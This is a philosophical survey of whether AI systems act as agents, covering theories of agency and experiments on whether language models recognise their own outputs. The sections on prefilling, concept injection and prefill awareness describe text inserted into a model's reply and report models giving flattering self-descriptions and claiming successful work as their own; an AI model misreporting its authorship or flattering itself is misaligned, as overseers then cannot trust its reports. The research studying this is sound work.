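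Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, denies that AI systems act. He thinks agency requires an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, a possible alternative outcome, a moment of conscious decision and ultimately responsibility. He argues that AI systems get their goals from outside and behave deterministically, and that developers built in any randomness. List could agree about the randomness but deny that it matters. Rehak's claim that AI systems have no internal representations is hard to reconcile with Gurnee and Tegmark's findings. He is right that nothing in a language model looks like a moment of conscious decision, but List thinks a system can choose without being conscious.

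### Which entity is the agent

If an AI system booked the appointment, the agent could be the computer, the trained network, or the network together with its memory, tools and current text. According to List, it is the whole AI system that the computer implements, not the physical device. He compares this to saying that a person, not her brain, has free will. The agent may be inactive between prompts, like a hibernating animal.

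With the hardware ruled out, the agent could still be either the language model or a character the model is used to run. In 2023 Joon Sung Park and his colleagues created Smallville, a virtual town with 25 characters. At each step, software collected a character's biography, goals, recent observations and relevant memories, asked a language model what the character should do next, and carried out the answer in the town. One character, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited other characters and coordinated the event. If the language model were the agent, it would have been sending invitations to itself. It is more natural to count 25 agents, each made up of its own memory and goals together with the model's processing.

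*AI Wellbeing* (2025), by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini, discusses the same characters and argues that language agents plausibly have beliefs and desires. To exclude puppets and fictional characters, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose that something lacks mental states of its own if another being's beliefs and desires about its behaviour explain everything it does. They think this doesn't exclude language agents, because no designer has beliefs about their particular outputs. But if the language model itself has beliefs about what the party planner would do, and these produce her behaviour, she is more like a character in a novel that the model is writing. Whether she has mental states of her own therefore depends partly on whether the model represents her goals from outside or simply processes information in the way those goals require.

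Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that any measurement of a system's agency must be relative to a frame of reference. If they are right, there may be no single answer to whether the memory file is part of the agent. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that this makes agency a matter of perspective. The objection is not decisive, because speed is also relative to a frame and people still treat it as a matter of fact. For the woman's appointment, the useful frame includes the text and the tools, because the network alone has no information about her calendar.

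### Keshet's argument

Keshet presented the opposite conclusion at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. His argument concerns transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models:

1. Only an agent that can commit itself to what it does can be morally responsible.
2. To make commitments, an agent needs both intrinsic intentionality and a capacity for self-attributed action.
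3. An agent that can make commitments has free will in the sense that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformers have no intrinsic intentionality and cannot attribute actions to themselves, so they lack this free will.
5. It is therefore a mistake to hold transformers morally responsible.

To support the first premise, Keshet contrasts someone who deliberately deceives another person with someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. The deceiver's act expresses a commitment to a course of action, and he can be asked to justify that commitment or take it back, whereas the movements in the seizure express no such commitment.

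The second premise is about what it takes to have a commitment. Intentionality here means being about something. When a person thinks there is a dog in the yard, the thought means something to her, and she is mistaken if there is no dog. A thermometer that displays 22°C is about the temperature only because people read it that way, and if the display is wrong, the thermometer is faulty, not mistaken. Keshet calls the thought's intentionality intrinsic and the thermometer's derived. A person who makes a promise must also be able to regard keeping it as her own act, which is what Keshet means by self-attributed action.

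The third premise treats free will as acting for reasons and owning what one does. This does not require indeterminism, so Keshet, like List, thinks chance cannot make a system free.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise. Keshet says that training rewards a network for matching statistical patterns in language, not for grasping meaning or truth, and that tokens connect to the world only through people's interpretations. In his view, models that also process images or sound still rely mostly on text, and models have no unified point of view from which to endorse or disown an output. A model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep promises and justify breaking them in another, without treating either statement as binding. He thinks that models that generate several lines of reasoning and select the most frequent answer do not recognise any of those lines as giving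 a reason.

He is surely right that sampling is not choosing, because whether a program draws "ten" or "eleven" depends on a random number that has nothing to do with the woman's interests. But this does not show that the system never chooses. If ten o'clock is the only free time, the network may give "ten" a probability close to one, so the draw hardly matters. Any choosing would be in the computation that made "ten" so probable. In Schurger's model of Libet's experiment, noise also helps determine when a person flexes her wrist, and nobody concludes from this that she did not flex it.

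Keshet's account of training leaves out most of post-training. He says that developers use sampling only after training, but in reinforcement learning the network samples replies during training, and the algorithm adjusts the network according to how those replies score. One therefore cannot infer what the network lacks from its initial training to predict text. Reinforcement learning does not prove that the network understands anything, however, since a reward can reinforce a trick that works without understanding.

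Keshet's reply to functionalism has a similar gap. Functionalists think a state is a belief or a desire because of its causal role. Keshet answers that matching a person's inputs and outputs does not make a system's states meaningful to it. But most functionalists also care about the organisation between inputs and outputs. He allows that intrinsic intentionality may be physical, in which case some arrangement of matter must be enough for it. A description of a brain in terms of firing rates would not mention commitments either.

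Other accounts of meaning do not depend on an interpreter. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses Jumbly Grindrod's proposal, based on the work of the philosopher Ruth Millikan, that a model's words are about things in the world because the model produces them using a mapping between its internal states and those things. The paper answers that the model might use such a mapping without doing so intentionally. This seems right, so a sentence could have a meaning of its own even if producing it is not an action. Keshet's second premise joins the question of meaning to the question of action.

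Even if all five steps of Keshet's argument are correct, the conclusion is about responsibility. Keshet describes the argument as showing that language models lack genuine agency, but this follows only if "agency" means the kind that can bear commitments. A cat that stalks a bird acts, though it makes no commitments. Researchers can test, at least in part, whether models attribute outputs to themselves.

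### Learning from outcomes

On another group of theories, whether a system is an agent depends on how it came to behave as it does. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, starts from a proposal by Fred Dretske. In Dretske's example, a bird that has found red pellets good to eat learns to peck at them. A state of its visual system that correlates with red pellets comes to cause pecking because of that correlation. Dretske thought this was enough to make the pecking an action.

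Butlin objects that AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts images into a thousand categories, meets the same conditions. It learned to label pictures of pandas correctly because certain internal patterns correlated with pandas. But AlexNet pursues no goal, and its labels don't affect which picture comes next. In Butlin's view, agents must also learn to produce outputs for their instrumental value, which is their tendency to lead to situations where the agent can do better later.

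Reinforcement learning provides this. In one common method, Q-learning, the system keeps an estimate Q of how much future reward each action will bring in each situation. After an action, it adjusts the estimate in proportion to

R + γQ(next) − Q(current)

where R is the immediate reward, γ is a number up to 1 that discounts later rewards, and Q(next) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation. Suppose that checking a calendar earns no reward but makes a successful booking possible, which the system values at 10. With γ at 0.9 and a current estimate of 2 for checking the calendar, the result is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7. The estimate rises, and the system becomes more likely to check the calendar next time. Language models learn by other algorithms, but these can also give credit to early steps that lead to later success.

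Butlin concluded in 2022 that language models trained only to predict text are not agents, because their outputs during training never affect their later inputs. Fine-tuning can change this. According to Sorbonne Université's slides, he later described models trained only to predict text as borderline cases, since they can learn to some extent from a prompt. He counted chatbots trained with reinforcement learning as agents with some qualification, and said that the Smallville characters and systems that evaluate their own attempts and try again are clearly agents. He still doubted that any of them had desires, which he thinks require more than representing a goal. By the 2022 standard, an AI system that has learned from rewards for whole tasks involving tools should also count as an agent.

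Butlin's theory allows that a system remains an agent after its developers freeze its parameters, because its earlier learning still explains its outputs. It also implies that a system that learned only to copy an agent's outputs would not be an agent, even if it behaved in the same way. Developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, so a large model might book appointments as an agent while a small one with the same skill did not. Butlin accepts such consequences because he thinks that goals depend on history, as the function of a heart depends on evolution. This conclusion is less plausible if the question is who is booking the appointment now. His later view makes the problem less serious, because the small model could still learn from its memory and mistakes during a task.

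Kagan and his colleagues propose a stricter condition, that a system's own activity must change the rules by which it processes information. They consider this necessary for agency but not sufficient. A language model with fixed parameters appears to fail the condition, although the growing text arguably changes how the model processes what comes next. If the condition does exclude such models, it seems too strong, because it would also exclude a person who could still carry out plans but had lost all ability to adapt.

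Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, thinks that a single yes or no hides too much. He proposes five dimensions, and learning matters mainly to planning and partly to autonomy. Applied to the woman's AI agent, they give a mixed profile:

- *Goal-directedness* is the tendency to seek certain states in varied circumstances. The agent has at least some, because it keeps looking for a free morning.
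- *Autonomy* includes starting to behave without a prompt and relying on what one has learned. The agent waits for a request, but much of its behaviour comes from learning.
- *Efficacy* is affecting the world without someone else's help. A model that only outputs text has none, and the booking tool supplies some unless the woman must approve each step.
- *Planning* requires a learned sensitivity to instrumental value, as in Butlin's theory.
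- *Intentionality*, which here means acting for reasons, requires beliefs and perhaps the ability to reflect on one's reasons and revise them.

Dung allows that even a plain text predictor may have the minimal goal of accurate prediction, so he sets the threshold for agency lower than Butlin does. His approach describes the differences between systems well. But a supporter of the non-reductive view will say that a high score on all five dimensions doesn't establish whether the system itself brings anything about.

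### Living things and integrated systems

Some philosophers and biologists think that no amount of learning would help, because only a system that maintains itself can act. Fourie summarises the conditions this view usually relies on. The system must create and maintain its own boundary, without an observer deciding where it ends. Its standards of success must come from what it needs to continue existing. And it must actively regulate its exchanges with its surroundings. A bacterium meets all three conditions. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply the conditions to systems such as ChatGPT and conclude that they are not agents. The biologist Johannes Jaeger similarly argues that organisms can set their own goals because they continually produce themselves, whereas an algorithm gets its goals and its environment from someone else.

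These conditions identify a real difference. If a bacterium stops finding food, it dies, but the AI agent loses nothing if the woman misses the dentist. Adding tools would not change that. The claim that only standards that come from survival can make something an action needs more argument. People pursue many goals that have nothing to do with survival, and a hunger striker acts against their own survival. Supporters can reply that such goals could arise only in a being that already had the goal of surviving. That may be true of evolution on earth, but Butlin's account offers another source of standards, since learning also preserves behaviour because of its effects.

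The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and his colleagues deny agency to computers for a different reason. According to their integrated information theory, consciousness is a structure of causes and effects that a physical system has in itself and that is more than the structures of its parts. They hold that only something with such a structure truly exists and can truly cause anything, so when a person decides, the cause is the conscious whole rather than her neurons. A conventional digital computer breaks up into many small units that are barely integrated, so on their theory it could not make a decision even if it perfectly simulated a human brain. A machine with suitably connected physical parts might be able to make decisions while running the same program.

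If integrated information theory is correct, List's test fails completely, because goals could explain the behavior of two systems equally well even though only one of the systems caused anything. But the theory is very controversial among consciousness researchers, and it implies that some simple grids of components are conscious even though they do nothing intelligent. List treats consciousness and free will as separate, and notes that most philosophers do too. Someone who doubts the theory as an account of consciousness has little independent reason to accept what it implies about action.

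### What the non-reductive views imply

Steward's 2012 paper and Nida-Rümelin's 2017 essay predate today's AI agents, so their implications for these systems have to be inferred. Steward thinks an agent has a power to do something or not, and that nothing may settle beforehand which it does. She also thinks some things must be up to the agent. Similarly, in AI research, van Lier proposes in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* that the word "agent" be reserved for entities that things can be "up to".

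If the text and the seed fix every output, Steward's theory implies that the AI agent settles nothing and does not act. If a truly random physical source, such as radioactive decay, replaced the seed, nothing would settle the output beforehand, but the decay would settle it rather than the system. Steward would need the system as a whole to control what its parts do. But critics say the same about brains, where chance events in neurons also seem to settle the outcome in place of the animal. So her theory excludes AI agents with a random source only if she can show that animals control their parts in a way that such agents could not. Her argument about coordination does not show this, because AI software also coordinates its parts.

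Nida-Rümelin's conditions are easier to apply. On her view, a being is active only if it is a conscious individual and earlier physical events do not determine its behaviour. An AI agent with a fixed seed fails the second condition, and adding a random source would not make it conscious. Many people have the impression that a chatbot is actively replying to them, and she thinks such impressions deserve trust unless there are compelling scientific reasons against them. There is such a reason here, because engineers designed the system to compute its outputs from the text and the seed. Her position on AI is therefore consistent, but the chatbot case shows that people readily perceive activity in systems that are not active by her standard.

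The verdicts differ mainly because the accounts have different requirements. "Inferred" marks a verdict that follows from an account's requirements but that the account's supporters do not state in the works discussed here.

| Account | What it requires | Verdict on AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Standard causal theory | States that work like beliefs, desires and intentions and cause outputs in the right way | They act if they have such states (inferred) |
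| List | The best explanation treats the system as choosing between options and controlling what it does | Possible for some systems, even with deterministic code |
| Keshet | Intrinsic intentionality and self-attributed action, for the agency that responsibility needs | No, for systems based on transformers |
| Butlin | Learned sensitivity to instrumental value | Yes for many; no or borderline for plain text predictors |
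| Dung | Degrees of goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality | Agents to some degree (partly inferred) |
| Kagan and colleagues | At least, processing rules that change with the system's own activity | Doubtful while parameters are fixed (inferred) |
| Barandiaran and Almendros; Jaeger | Living self-maintenance | No |
| Tononi and colleagues | An integrated causal structure in the physical system | No, on conventional digital computers |
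| Steward | A power to act or not that nothing settles in advance | No, if text and seed fix the output; disputed with a random source (inferred) |
| Nida-Rümelin | A conscious individual whose behaviour earlier physical events do not determine | No, if text and seed fix the output or the system is not conscious (inferred) |

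## Whether language models treat their outputs as their own

Experiments can partly test Keshet's claim that transformers cannot attribute actions to themselves. A researcher can insert words into a model's reply and check whether the model treats them differently from words it produced.

A prefill is text that someone else puts in the assistant's part of a conversation, as though the model had written it. This is easy to do because a conversation reaches the model as one long text, with markers that separate the user's part from the assistant's. The model's outputs normally fill the assistant's part, but the marker is the same for a prefill, so it does not show who wrote the words.

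The network can also use the activity it computes at each token, which yields the probabilities for the next token and is stored for use later in the text. Suppose the AI agent booking the dental appointment has read the calendar, and its activity strongly favours "Friday". If someone fills in "Monday", the stored activity does not match that word. There is no mismatch if they fill in "Friday", because the network computes the same thing whoever put the word there. So a model with only the text to go on can at best distinguish what it would have written from what it would not.

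### A word the model did not choose

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Anthropic's Claude models draw this distinction. The prompt asked what word came to mind on reading a sentence such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly." Lindsey filled in a random word, such as "bread", as the model's answer, then asked whether the model had meant to say it or whether it was an accident. The models usually replied that it was an accident.

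This alone shows little. "Bread" is an odd response to a sentence about a clock, and anyone who read the conversation could guess that something had gone wrong. To find out whether the reply depended on the model's earlier internal activity, Lindsey used concept injection, which adds a pattern that stands for a word to the activity of the network:

1. Record the activity h in one layer of the network just before it replies to "Tell me about bread."
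2. Subtract the average activity for the same request about a hundred other words. The difference, v, stands for bread.
3. While the network reads a different text, replace its activity h in that layer with h + sv, where s is the strength of the injection.

When researchers added the bread pattern as the model read the sentence, before it reached the prefilled word, the model more often replied that it had meant to say "bread". It also invented a reason why bread had come to mind. In one case the reason was so strange that the model then took it back.

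Lindsey repeated this with 50 random pairs of sentence and word. Injecting the pattern for an unrelated word did not have the same effect, so disturbing the network was not enough. Injecting the right pattern after the prefilled word, while the network processed the question about it, did not produce the effect either. The effect was largest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the experiment, and many of the others showed it to a lesser degree. However, the comparison between models uses the layer and injection strength that worked best for each, so it shows what can happen under favourable conditions rather than what usually happens. The experiment also used only one wording of the question.

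Lindsey interprets the stored activity as something like an intention. The pattern for bread comes from a moment when the model was about to talk about bread, so adding it might make the model's earlier state look like a plan to say the word. But the pattern was injected while the network was reading the sentence, and might instead have made the sentence seem to be about bread. In that case, "bread" may have seemed a natural answer even without a plan to say it. On either interpretation, the reply depended on the network's earlier activity as well as the words of the conversation, which had not changed.

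The result is strikingly similar to that of I Spy, where the timing of the word mattered in the same way.

### Greater certainty on its own text

A model might also treat its own words differently without anyone asking about them. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for this in the entropy of a model's predictions, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token:

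H = −Σ p ln p

The sum covers every possible token, and p is each token's probability. If "Friday", "Thursday" and "Monday" have probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 per cent, the entropy is about 0.83 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If one token is certain, the entropy is zero.

Five post-trained models from different developers answered the same 20 prompts. Each model then read all five sets of answers and had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If one model's prose had just been more predictable, the other models should also have had their lowest entropy on it, but they did not. A base model, which has had no post-training, had about the same entropy regardless of who wrote the text.

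Overall, G. and Lindsey report that entropy is three to four times lower on a model's own text than on text from elsewhere. The gap between a model's own answers and other models' answers is close to zero at about 2 billion parameters and grows with model size, reaching 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion.

They also followed one model, OLMo-3, through its training. The gap was essentially absent at first. It appeared after training on examples of good replies, but only for text in the assistant's part of a conversation. Training on preferences between replies extended it to text elsewhere, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers widened it. The first two of these stages can be done without the network's own current outputs, so the gap can apparently arise without the network learning from the consequences of its own outputs, which Butlin's theory requires for agency.

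It is less clear that the effect deserves the name "self-recognition", which the paper gives it. A model's own text mostly consists of tokens that the model found probable. The network could therefore respond to its own text just by keeping track of how surprising each token is, without representing who wrote it. The surprise S of a token is −ln p. In the example above, it is 0.41 for "Friday" and 2.41 for "Monday". G. and Lindsey added single tokens to a text and found that the entropy of the next prediction changed roughly as follows:

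ΔH/H ≈ a(S − H)/H + β

Here a is the sensitivity to surprise, and β is the change when a token is exactly as surprising as expected. The fraction (S − H)/H is about −0.5 for "Friday" and about 1.9 for "Monday", so "Monday" leaves the model much less certain about what comes next. In conversations β was strongly negative, so the model became more certain even when tokens were no more predictable than expected. When the researchers pushed the network's activity toward its pattern for high surprise, entropy rose, which suggests that the network uses this measure rather than merely containing it.

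The researchers do not know how a model determines that a text is its own, but they suspect that it uses style and the habits of the assistant character as well as surprise. Models told to write as pirates were still most certain when reading their own pirate talk, so the assistant's usual manner cannot be the whole explanation. But this certainty need not mean that a model recognises itself as the author, since a person can find her own dialect easiest to follow without recognising herself as the speaker.

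### Reporting a prefill

G. and Lindsey then asked Llama 3.1, a model with 70 billion parameters, whether its answer had begun with a prefill. They used pairs of requests such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting" and "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". Given the first request, the post-trained model chose among far fewer foods than the base model did, as if its choice were largely fixed before it began to answer. When a prefill such as "Haggis is" followed the first request, the rest of the answer was more uncertain than when the same words followed the request to describe haggis.

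The researchers then replaced the stored activity from one request with that from the other, leaving the answer unchanged. In one test, the model had freely chosen a food, and the replacement made it look as though the request had been about haggis. The model then reported a prefill that had not occurred. The replacement had this effect in all eight subject areas, though in some only when it was made at the right time. The researchers also tested the reverse in five subjects where the model reliably detected a real prefill, giving "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. The replacement lowered this probability to below 0.01 in four subjects and to 0.16 in the fifth.

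The replacement worked even when it was made after the answer was finished, just before the model gave its verdict. The network therefore seems to compare the request with the answer only when it has to report on them, and the verdict was not a memory of something registered while writing. The comparison also does not use the measure of surprise. When the researchers applied only the part of the replacement that affected the network's representations of surprise and entropy, the verdict stayed the same, while the remaining part reproduced the whole effect.

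So a model can become less certain after text it did not write without reporting the change, and its report does not draw on that loss of certainty. Similarly, in the experiment with the robotic arm, people found a delayed stroke more ticklish although none of them noticed the delay. Because of this gap between certainty and report, the entropy results cannot be used as evidence that models' statements about their own authorship are reliable.

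### Detection in longer texts

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study involving the UK AI Security Institute, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used prefills less obvious than a random word, which is easy to disown. They asked models 1,527 everyday questions, such as whether they preferred indie games or blockbusters. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way in seven different wordings. They then inserted text arguing for the other option into the model's reasoning, the first 25 words or so of its answer, or an earlier turn of the conversation. Afterwards they asked the model to label its part of the conversation "me" or "not me".

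Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9 and 35 per cent of these prefills, depending on where they were, and never labelled its own text "not me". With the most helpful prompting, it detected 95 per cent of the prefills placed in its reasoning. However, warning models about prefills in advance also led them to disown more of their own text.

Models often went back to their usual preference without reporting a prefill. For example, a reply that began by praising blockbuster games might end by choosing indie games. How accurately a model detected prefills was almost unrelated to how often it changed course (r = 0.08). Detection depended mainly on whether the prefill's style was unfamiliar, while changing course depended mainly on whether its opinion was unfamiliar. A change of course is therefore not a reliable sign that the model recognised someone else's words, since people also change their minds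 about things they wrote themselves.

In records of attempts to repair software, GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini were more likely to claim an attempt as their own if it had succeeded. Apparent success similarly raised people's ratings of their own agency in Schreiner and colleagues' experiment. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled nearly every attempt "not me", including most of its own successful ones. But it did best in another test, in which the experimenters replaced single turns in ordinary conversations. Given one original turn and one replacement, it had about an 80 per cent chance of rating the replacement as more likely to be foreign.

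In some records, hidden formatting tags revealed which text the model had not written, and removing them changed the models' answers considerably. Wang and colleagues conclude that models rely partly on superficial cues and not on a deep notion of authorship. When the experimenters asked models only to continue a conversation, Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were the only ones to remark that an earlier turn was not theirs, and they did so rarely. Since models mostly draw this distinction when asked to, it probably plays a small part in what they ordinarily do.

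### Anomalies and self-knowledge

These findings are part of a larger dispute about whether language models can introspect, that is, report accurately on their own internal states because of those states. In another experiment, Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject a thought and asked whether it noticed one. At the best setting, Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the word in about 20 per cent of trials. It never reported an injection when there had been none. This ability depended most on activity about two thirds of the way through the network, whereas the prefill result depended most on activity just over halfway through, so the two abilities probably do not come from a single mechanism for self-observation.

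Later work makes even this success look more modest. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), a repetition of the experiment found that models notice that something unusual has happened but cannot reliably identify the concept, and often guess a common word. The paper also asks whether a model that accurately detects a change is representing its own state or only responding to an irregularity and then reporting one. *Latent Introspection* (2026) supports the second possibility by citing evidence that models cannot reliably distinguish a change to their internal activity from a matching change to the text they read. But it also finds that information about an injection is present in the middle layers of an open model and weakens before the output, so a model's replies may understate what its network registers.

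On the other side, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes an argument that injection is a good test because the pattern for "bread" has no direct connection with the idea of an injection. The pattern could easily make a model talk about bread, but the model needs some further step to report an injection. This argument is fair, and it shows that the network registers something about its own activity, though perhaps only that the activity is out of place.

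This criticism applies less to Lindsey's prefill result. The result depended on which word's pattern Lindsey injected, so the check behind the model's reply is sensitive to content and not just to irregularity.

Models are much less accurate about how they tend to behave. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine sets of tests, for example how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. The models included the more recent Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. A correlation of 1 between predictions and behaviour would mean that they rose and fell together exactly, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated.

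| What the model predicted from | Subject of the question | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | Itself | 0.04 |
| The exact test questions | Itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test questions | Capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |

Seeing the questions improved predictions of a model's behaviour, but other models' answers about themselves predicted that behaviour at least as well as the model's own answers did. The one clear effect of asking a model about itself was to make its answers more flattering. This is good evidence that models' descriptions of themselves mostly express a general theory of AI assistants. It does not contradict the prefill experiments, since a person can recognise a letter as one she wrote without being able to predict how she would behave in an emergency.

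*A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) offers a partial explanation for these poor results. Ordinary training never shows a network its own internal states, so it has little opportunity to learn to describe them. Geiping trained models to answer questions about these states, such as which part of the network had processed a given word, and they learned to do so. The poor results are therefore not inevitable for transformers. But the models' success after special training is not evidence that models without that training have the same ability.

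### Comparison with the human comparator

Lindsey suggests that in the prefill experiment, a circuit in the model checks whether a reply is consistent with the model's earlier activity. According to the comparator model, a person's brain does something similar when she moves her hand.

| | A woman picking up a cup | A language model asked about its reply |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier record | A prediction from a copy of the motor command | Stored activity from before the reply |
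| Compared with | What she sees and feels | The words now in the reply |
| Result of a mismatch | The movement seems to come from outside | The model calls the words an accident or a prefill |

The woman's brain keeps a copy of the command that actually went to her muscles, but a language model's stored activity shows only how probable each token was, because a separate program draws the token. If that program drew "Monday", with a probability of 9 per cent, the word would fit the stored activity no better than if someone else had filled it in. The model might then report that it had not produced the word, even though it had. People can also be wrong about their own movements, but the comparator at least has information about which command the brain issued.

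In this respect the model's reports fit Wegner and Wheatley's theory better, since it holds that people feel they caused an action when they infer this from having had a thought that matches it. The injected pattern for bread acts as that thought, and the model's invented reason resembles the belief that patients with utilisation behaviour form about their intentions after they act.

Neither comparison gives a reason to think that the model experiences anything. Blakemore and her colleagues were explaining what people feel, and they could ask patients, whose reports they had independent reason to take seriously. A model has learned from a great many human descriptions of saying something deliberately or by mistake, so it could produce the right words without any feeling of ownership. Lindsey makes no claim about subjective experience.

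The results also don't support the existence of an irreducible agent. Researchers changed which outputs a model claimed as its own by changing its stored activity, as a reductionist would expect. A non-reductionist can accept this, because people's claims about their own movements can be manipulated too. But if a model reported that it, and not its internal states, caused its replies, this would be weak evidence for an irreducible agent, because a comparison of internal states might have produced the report.

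A model may act even when it does not claim its output as its own. A man with a delusion of control who picks up a pen has still picked it up, even if he denies doing so. Under most theories of action, a model that wrongly denied making a booking would likewise still have made it.

The experiments count against Keshet's premise as he states it. Some transformers distinguish, though unreliably, between words that fit their earlier activity and words that do not, and they call only the first kind their own. This is self-attribution in a functional sense. Keshet could answer that commitment requires more, because someone who makes a promise must later treat keeping it as her own task. A model that says it meant "bread" has accepted a word, but these experiments do not show that accepting it affects what the model does next. To test for commitment, researchers would have to see whether models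 that claim a statement as their own are more likely to stand by it, or to correct it openly, than models that disown the same statement.

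## Whether an action can be one's own when others made the agent

Even if a language model could reliably tell which words it had produced, its developers would still have given it the dispositions that produced them. Some philosophers think that an agent's actions are not fully its own if others gave it the dispositions behind them, though most of their examples concern people.

Calling an action someone's own can mean that it expresses what she endorses, or that she is its ultimate source. Each is a stronger claim than that she acted. A person can do something on purpose that she wholly rejects, and she can endorse a way of life that other people secretly chose for her.

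### Endorsement

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Frankfurt described an addict who hates his addiction. He craves the drug but also wants to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to govern what he does. He still finds a needle and measures out a dose, which counts as acting on the standard causal theory. But Frankfurt thought the craving moves him against his will, because he identifies with the desire to abstain. A willing addict does the same thing, but because he is glad of his craving, Frankfurt thought he makes the action his own.

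Frankfurt at first explained identification by levels of desire. An addict's craving is a first-order desire. If he wants his wish to abstain to win out over the craving, that is a second-order desire. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is just another desire. The addict might come to see this one as a relic of a strict upbringing and want to be rid of it. If he needs a third-order desire to endorse it, he will need a fourth-order desire to endorse that one, and so on without end.

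Frankfurt later said that the regress stops when a person is satisfied with a desire, meaning that he has no tendency to change it. Bratman pointed out that a depressed person might also lack that tendency. On Bratman's own view, the addict might have a policy of not counting his craving as a reason when he decides what to do. The policy shows where he stands because it organises his thoughts and plans over months and years, and on many theories such connections help make him the same person over time. It needs no further endorsement, so the regress does not start. Hornsby may be right, though, that few people have such policies.

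Frankfurt and Bratman both judge whether an action is a person's own by how the person's attitudes fit together now, not by where they came from. Someone who could implant a craving could presumably also implant a policy of giving in to it, and the victim would then pass both tests.

### The ultimate source

Galen Strawson argued in 1994 that nobody is the ultimate source of what they do:

1. When a person acts for a reason, what she does depends on what she is like mentally, including her values and her ways of deciding.
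2. So to be ultimately responsible for what she does, she must be ultimately responsible for what she is like, at least in the respects that matter.
3. For that, she must have chosen to be like this, using principles of choice that she already had.
4. She must then be ultimately responsible for those principles too, and so must have chosen them by still earlier ones.
5. Nobody can complete an infinite series of choices, so nobody is ultimately responsible for anything.

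This argument doesn't depend on determinism, since the woman would be no more the source of her values if chance had produced them. A defender of agent causation could dispute the opening premise by holding that the woman herself, rather than her character, causes her decision. But if she decides for reasons, those reasons seem to have mattered to her because of what she was already like.

It is easier to deny that an agent must be responsible for her own character. A person can be the author of a letter without having invented the language it is written in. Strawson means a responsibility so complete that it could make eternal punishment just, but owning an action may require much less.

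His argument also does not distinguish machines from people, since neither chose the values they started with. Anyone who thinks that training prevents an AI system's actions from being its own therefore needs a less demanding standard for being the source of an action, one that ordinary people can meet.

### The four-case and zygote arguments

Pereboom and Mele have each proposed an argument that starts with manipulated people and draws a conclusion about everyone else. Pereboom's uses four cases in which Professor Plum kills Ms. White for selfish reasons. In each case, earlier causes make his decision certain, yet he meets the main conditions that compatibilists have proposed for freedom: the decision fits his character, he endorses the desire behind it, and he is generally able to respond to moral reasons.

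- **The button.** Just before Plum starts to deliberate, neuroscientists press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish. He would not have killed White otherwise.
- **The program.** Neuroscientists program Plum at the start of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, intending that this will lead him to kill White.
- **The upbringing.** Plum's family and community train him rigorously, with the same result.
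- **The ordinary case.** Plum is an ordinary man in a deterministic world.

Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, sets out the argument roughly as follows:

1. Plum is not responsible in the button case.
2. No difference between one case and the next can explain why he would be responsible in one and not in the other.
3. So he is not responsible in the ordinary case.

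The ordinary Plum is like anyone else in a deterministic world, so if the argument works, nobody in such a world is responsible, at least in the basic-desert sense. Pereboom thinks Plum is excused in every case because factors beyond his control determine his decision. He denies that it matters whether those factors include other agents. Plum would be no more responsible if a machine that had formed by chance did the neuroscientists' work.

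Mele's zygote argument needs only one comparison. Diana, who knows the laws of a deterministic universe and its exact state, wants a certain event to occur in thirty years. She works out which zygote would grow into a person who brings it about, and creates that zygote in a woman called Mary. The zygote becomes Ernie, a self-controlled man who thinks the matter over, judges the act best and does it. The argument then runs:

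1. Because of how Diana made his zygote, Ernie is not free or morally responsible.
2. For freedom and responsibility, there is no significant difference between how Ernie's zygote came to exist and how any normal human zygote does in a deterministic universe.
3. So nobody in a deterministic universe is free or morally responsible.

Mele does not think that compatibilists have to accept this, and expects them to say that Ernie is responsible. According to Schlosser, most critics have concentrated on the premise that Ernie is not responsible, but Schlosser himself rejects the claim that there is no significant difference.

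### Accepting that the manipulated agent is responsible

Frankfurt accepted that a manipulator could create a free and responsible person. *Artificial Moral Agency*, a thesis on whether machines can be responsible, quotes him as writing that "it is what we are, rather than the history of our development, that counts". Michael McKenna recommends starting from the ordinary case, where it is far from obvious that Plum is not responsible. If the cases really are alike, that doubt also applies to the button case. This is a fair reply, because the similarity between the cases does not settle which case's verdict should apply to the others.

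Another of Mele's examples makes the reply harder to accept. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost all of it. Her colleague Beth values many other things more, for reasons she has worked out over years. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he hires brainwashers to erase Beth's competing values and give her Ann's. Beth now loves her long hours and endorses them whenever she reflects on them critically. Frankfurt has to say that these hours are as much her own as Ann's are. Mele thinks they are not, and that only the two women's histories can explain why.

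The case is disturbing partly because the dean wronged the earlier Beth by taking away a life she had chosen. That wrong would remain even if everything she did afterwards were her own. Still, it seems too quick to credit her with the new values on the first morning she wakes up with them.

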